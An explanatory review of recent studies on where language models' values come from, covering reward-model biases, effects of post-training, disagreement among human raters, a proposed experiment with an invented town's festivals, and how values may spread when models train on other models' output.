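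These results don't refute the tenfold rate between American and Japanese lives. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and a rate of ten that fell by a factor of 2.47 would still be about four. But averaged over the five models, the least stable tenth of pairs varied by a factor of at least 22. Learning how a model would trade off lives in a hospital requires testing it on hospital decisions.

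Most of these choices were hypothetical. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Advice is closer to action, because people may follow it. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and relationships. The researchers measured how often the models favoured each value over the others, which doesn't show whether a friend would have given different advice.

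### Before and after post-training

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant through post-training, usually with human or AI feedback. If models learn values from what people record, base models should already show those values.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of seven base models and reports that all of them already distinguished five kinds of moral concern to some degree. Post-training changed these distinctions differently in different model families. A model needs such distinctions to write a convincing villain as much as to follow a norm, so having them doesn't show that it will follow one.

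Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found more direct evidence of values that come from the base model. They studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, on human ratings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Christian and colleagues found a similar difference across ten reward models and traced it to the base models.

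This supports the essay's claim that some values are in place before post-training. But Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of human text and still ended up with different values, so those values depend on which text developers choose and how they train on it.

Post-training also changes how well models predict people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. The games lasted several rounds, so players could build trust or take revenge. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained versions did better on single-round games, by about four to one, and on choices between simple lotteries, by about two to one.

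The Cosmos Institute essay cites this result as a sign that base models retain a wide range of human behaviour, which post-training then narrows. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to predict what people approve of instead of what they do. For example, someone who bluffs in a negotiation may prefer an assistant that recommends honesty. This gap between behaviour and approval resembles the difference between priorities and values, although people reflect much less when rating an answer than when deciding what to stand by.

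The effects of post-training differ between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norms. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that seven reward models were closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education, and that prompts asking for another group's views did not correct this. The commercial models that Wightman and colleagues tested were closest to the views of better-educated Europeans. These last two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that every system favours the same people.

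*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who took the World Values Survey. The models' answers formed a tight cluster, and most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which developers use to make models stable and controllable. If they are right, asking an assistant for its opinion is a poor way to find out what its training text contained.

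### Changing how often something appears

None of these studies shows whether models learned anything from what people choose to record. A model could learn that religion is important in Jordan from an encyclopedia or a survey report rather than from how often Jordanians write about it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how often something appears in the training data while keeping the explicit judgments about it the same.

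In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They trained models on 11 collections of answers, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance on the questions their training had covered. They also leaned towards the more common group on questions it hadn't covered, though less strongly. Letting them reason first reduced the exaggeration. This shows that models are sensitive to proportions, but the researchers varied the number of explicit opinions from each group, so the experiment only comes close to testing what models infer from what people choose to record.

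An experiment on selection patterns could use an invented town with two festivals, Lantern Night and the Boat Fair. Researchers would write diary entries that mention going to one or the other in equally neutral words, and a town calendar that gives the number of times each festival took place. They would then train copies of one base model on different versions:

| Times held (Lantern Night / Boat Fair) | Diary entries (Lantern Night / Boat Fair) | What the number of entries suggests | What the entries per festival suggest |
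|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 900 / 100 | Lantern Night matters more | Lantern Night matters more |
| 90 / 10 | 900 / 100 | Lantern Night matters more | They matter equally |
| 10 / 90 | 500 / 500 | They matter equally | Lantern Night matters more |

The researchers would ask each copy which festival the townspeople would fight harder to keep. A model whose answers followed the last column would have used the calendar as a baseline, while one whose answers followed the third column would have mistaken frequency for importance, like someone who infers from a photograph album that its owner prefers meals to concerts. Swapping the festivals' names in half of the copies would show whether the model simply favored lanterns over boats.

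Keeping the judgments fixed would be hard because readers disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 posts from X for 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition. But some took it as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at people, while others saw little humility in it.

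Across all the posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.201, even though the raters had completed training and passed a test. Epstein and colleagues call this measure conservative. If two people each see one value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

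GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.165 with those of individual people, slightly lower than people's ratings correlated with one another. Further training on posts that people agreed about raised the correlation to 0.294, and adjusting for each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. A model can therefore learn how a particular person interprets posts. Without a person's calibration answers, a model's value label is one interpretation among several, so many readers would need to check the diary entries in the festival experiment.

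### When models write the record

People now post text that chatbots wrote for them, and developers train models on the output of other models, as Talkie's developers did with Claude. Values can spread from model to model this way. Liu and colleagues used models that had learned to favour one group's opinions as teachers for smaller models. The training text contained no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up the teachers' preferences. Removing opinions from model-written text may therefore not stop these preferences from spreading. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained the smaller models on a teacher's output, so their experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a large collection that mixes text from many people and models.

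If models exaggerate the majority view in their training text, the imbalance could grow as later models train on their output. Suppose 60% of what people write about some question favours one answer, and a model trained on their text gives that answer 75% of the time. If half of the next model's training text comes from people and half from the first model, 67.5% of it will favour the majority answer. The second model might then exaggerate this larger imbalance.

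Chen and colleagues warn that advice from models could also make people's values more alike. If many people took a chatbot's advice to put their careers ahead of their friendships, their own writing might change too, and filtering out model-written text would not undo the change.

Model-written text also weakens the evidence about people's values that comes from what they choose to record. If a phone suggests a caption for a photograph and the owner accepts it, the caption mostly reflects which details the software tends to include. The owner's choices to take and keep the picture would be better evidence of what they care about.
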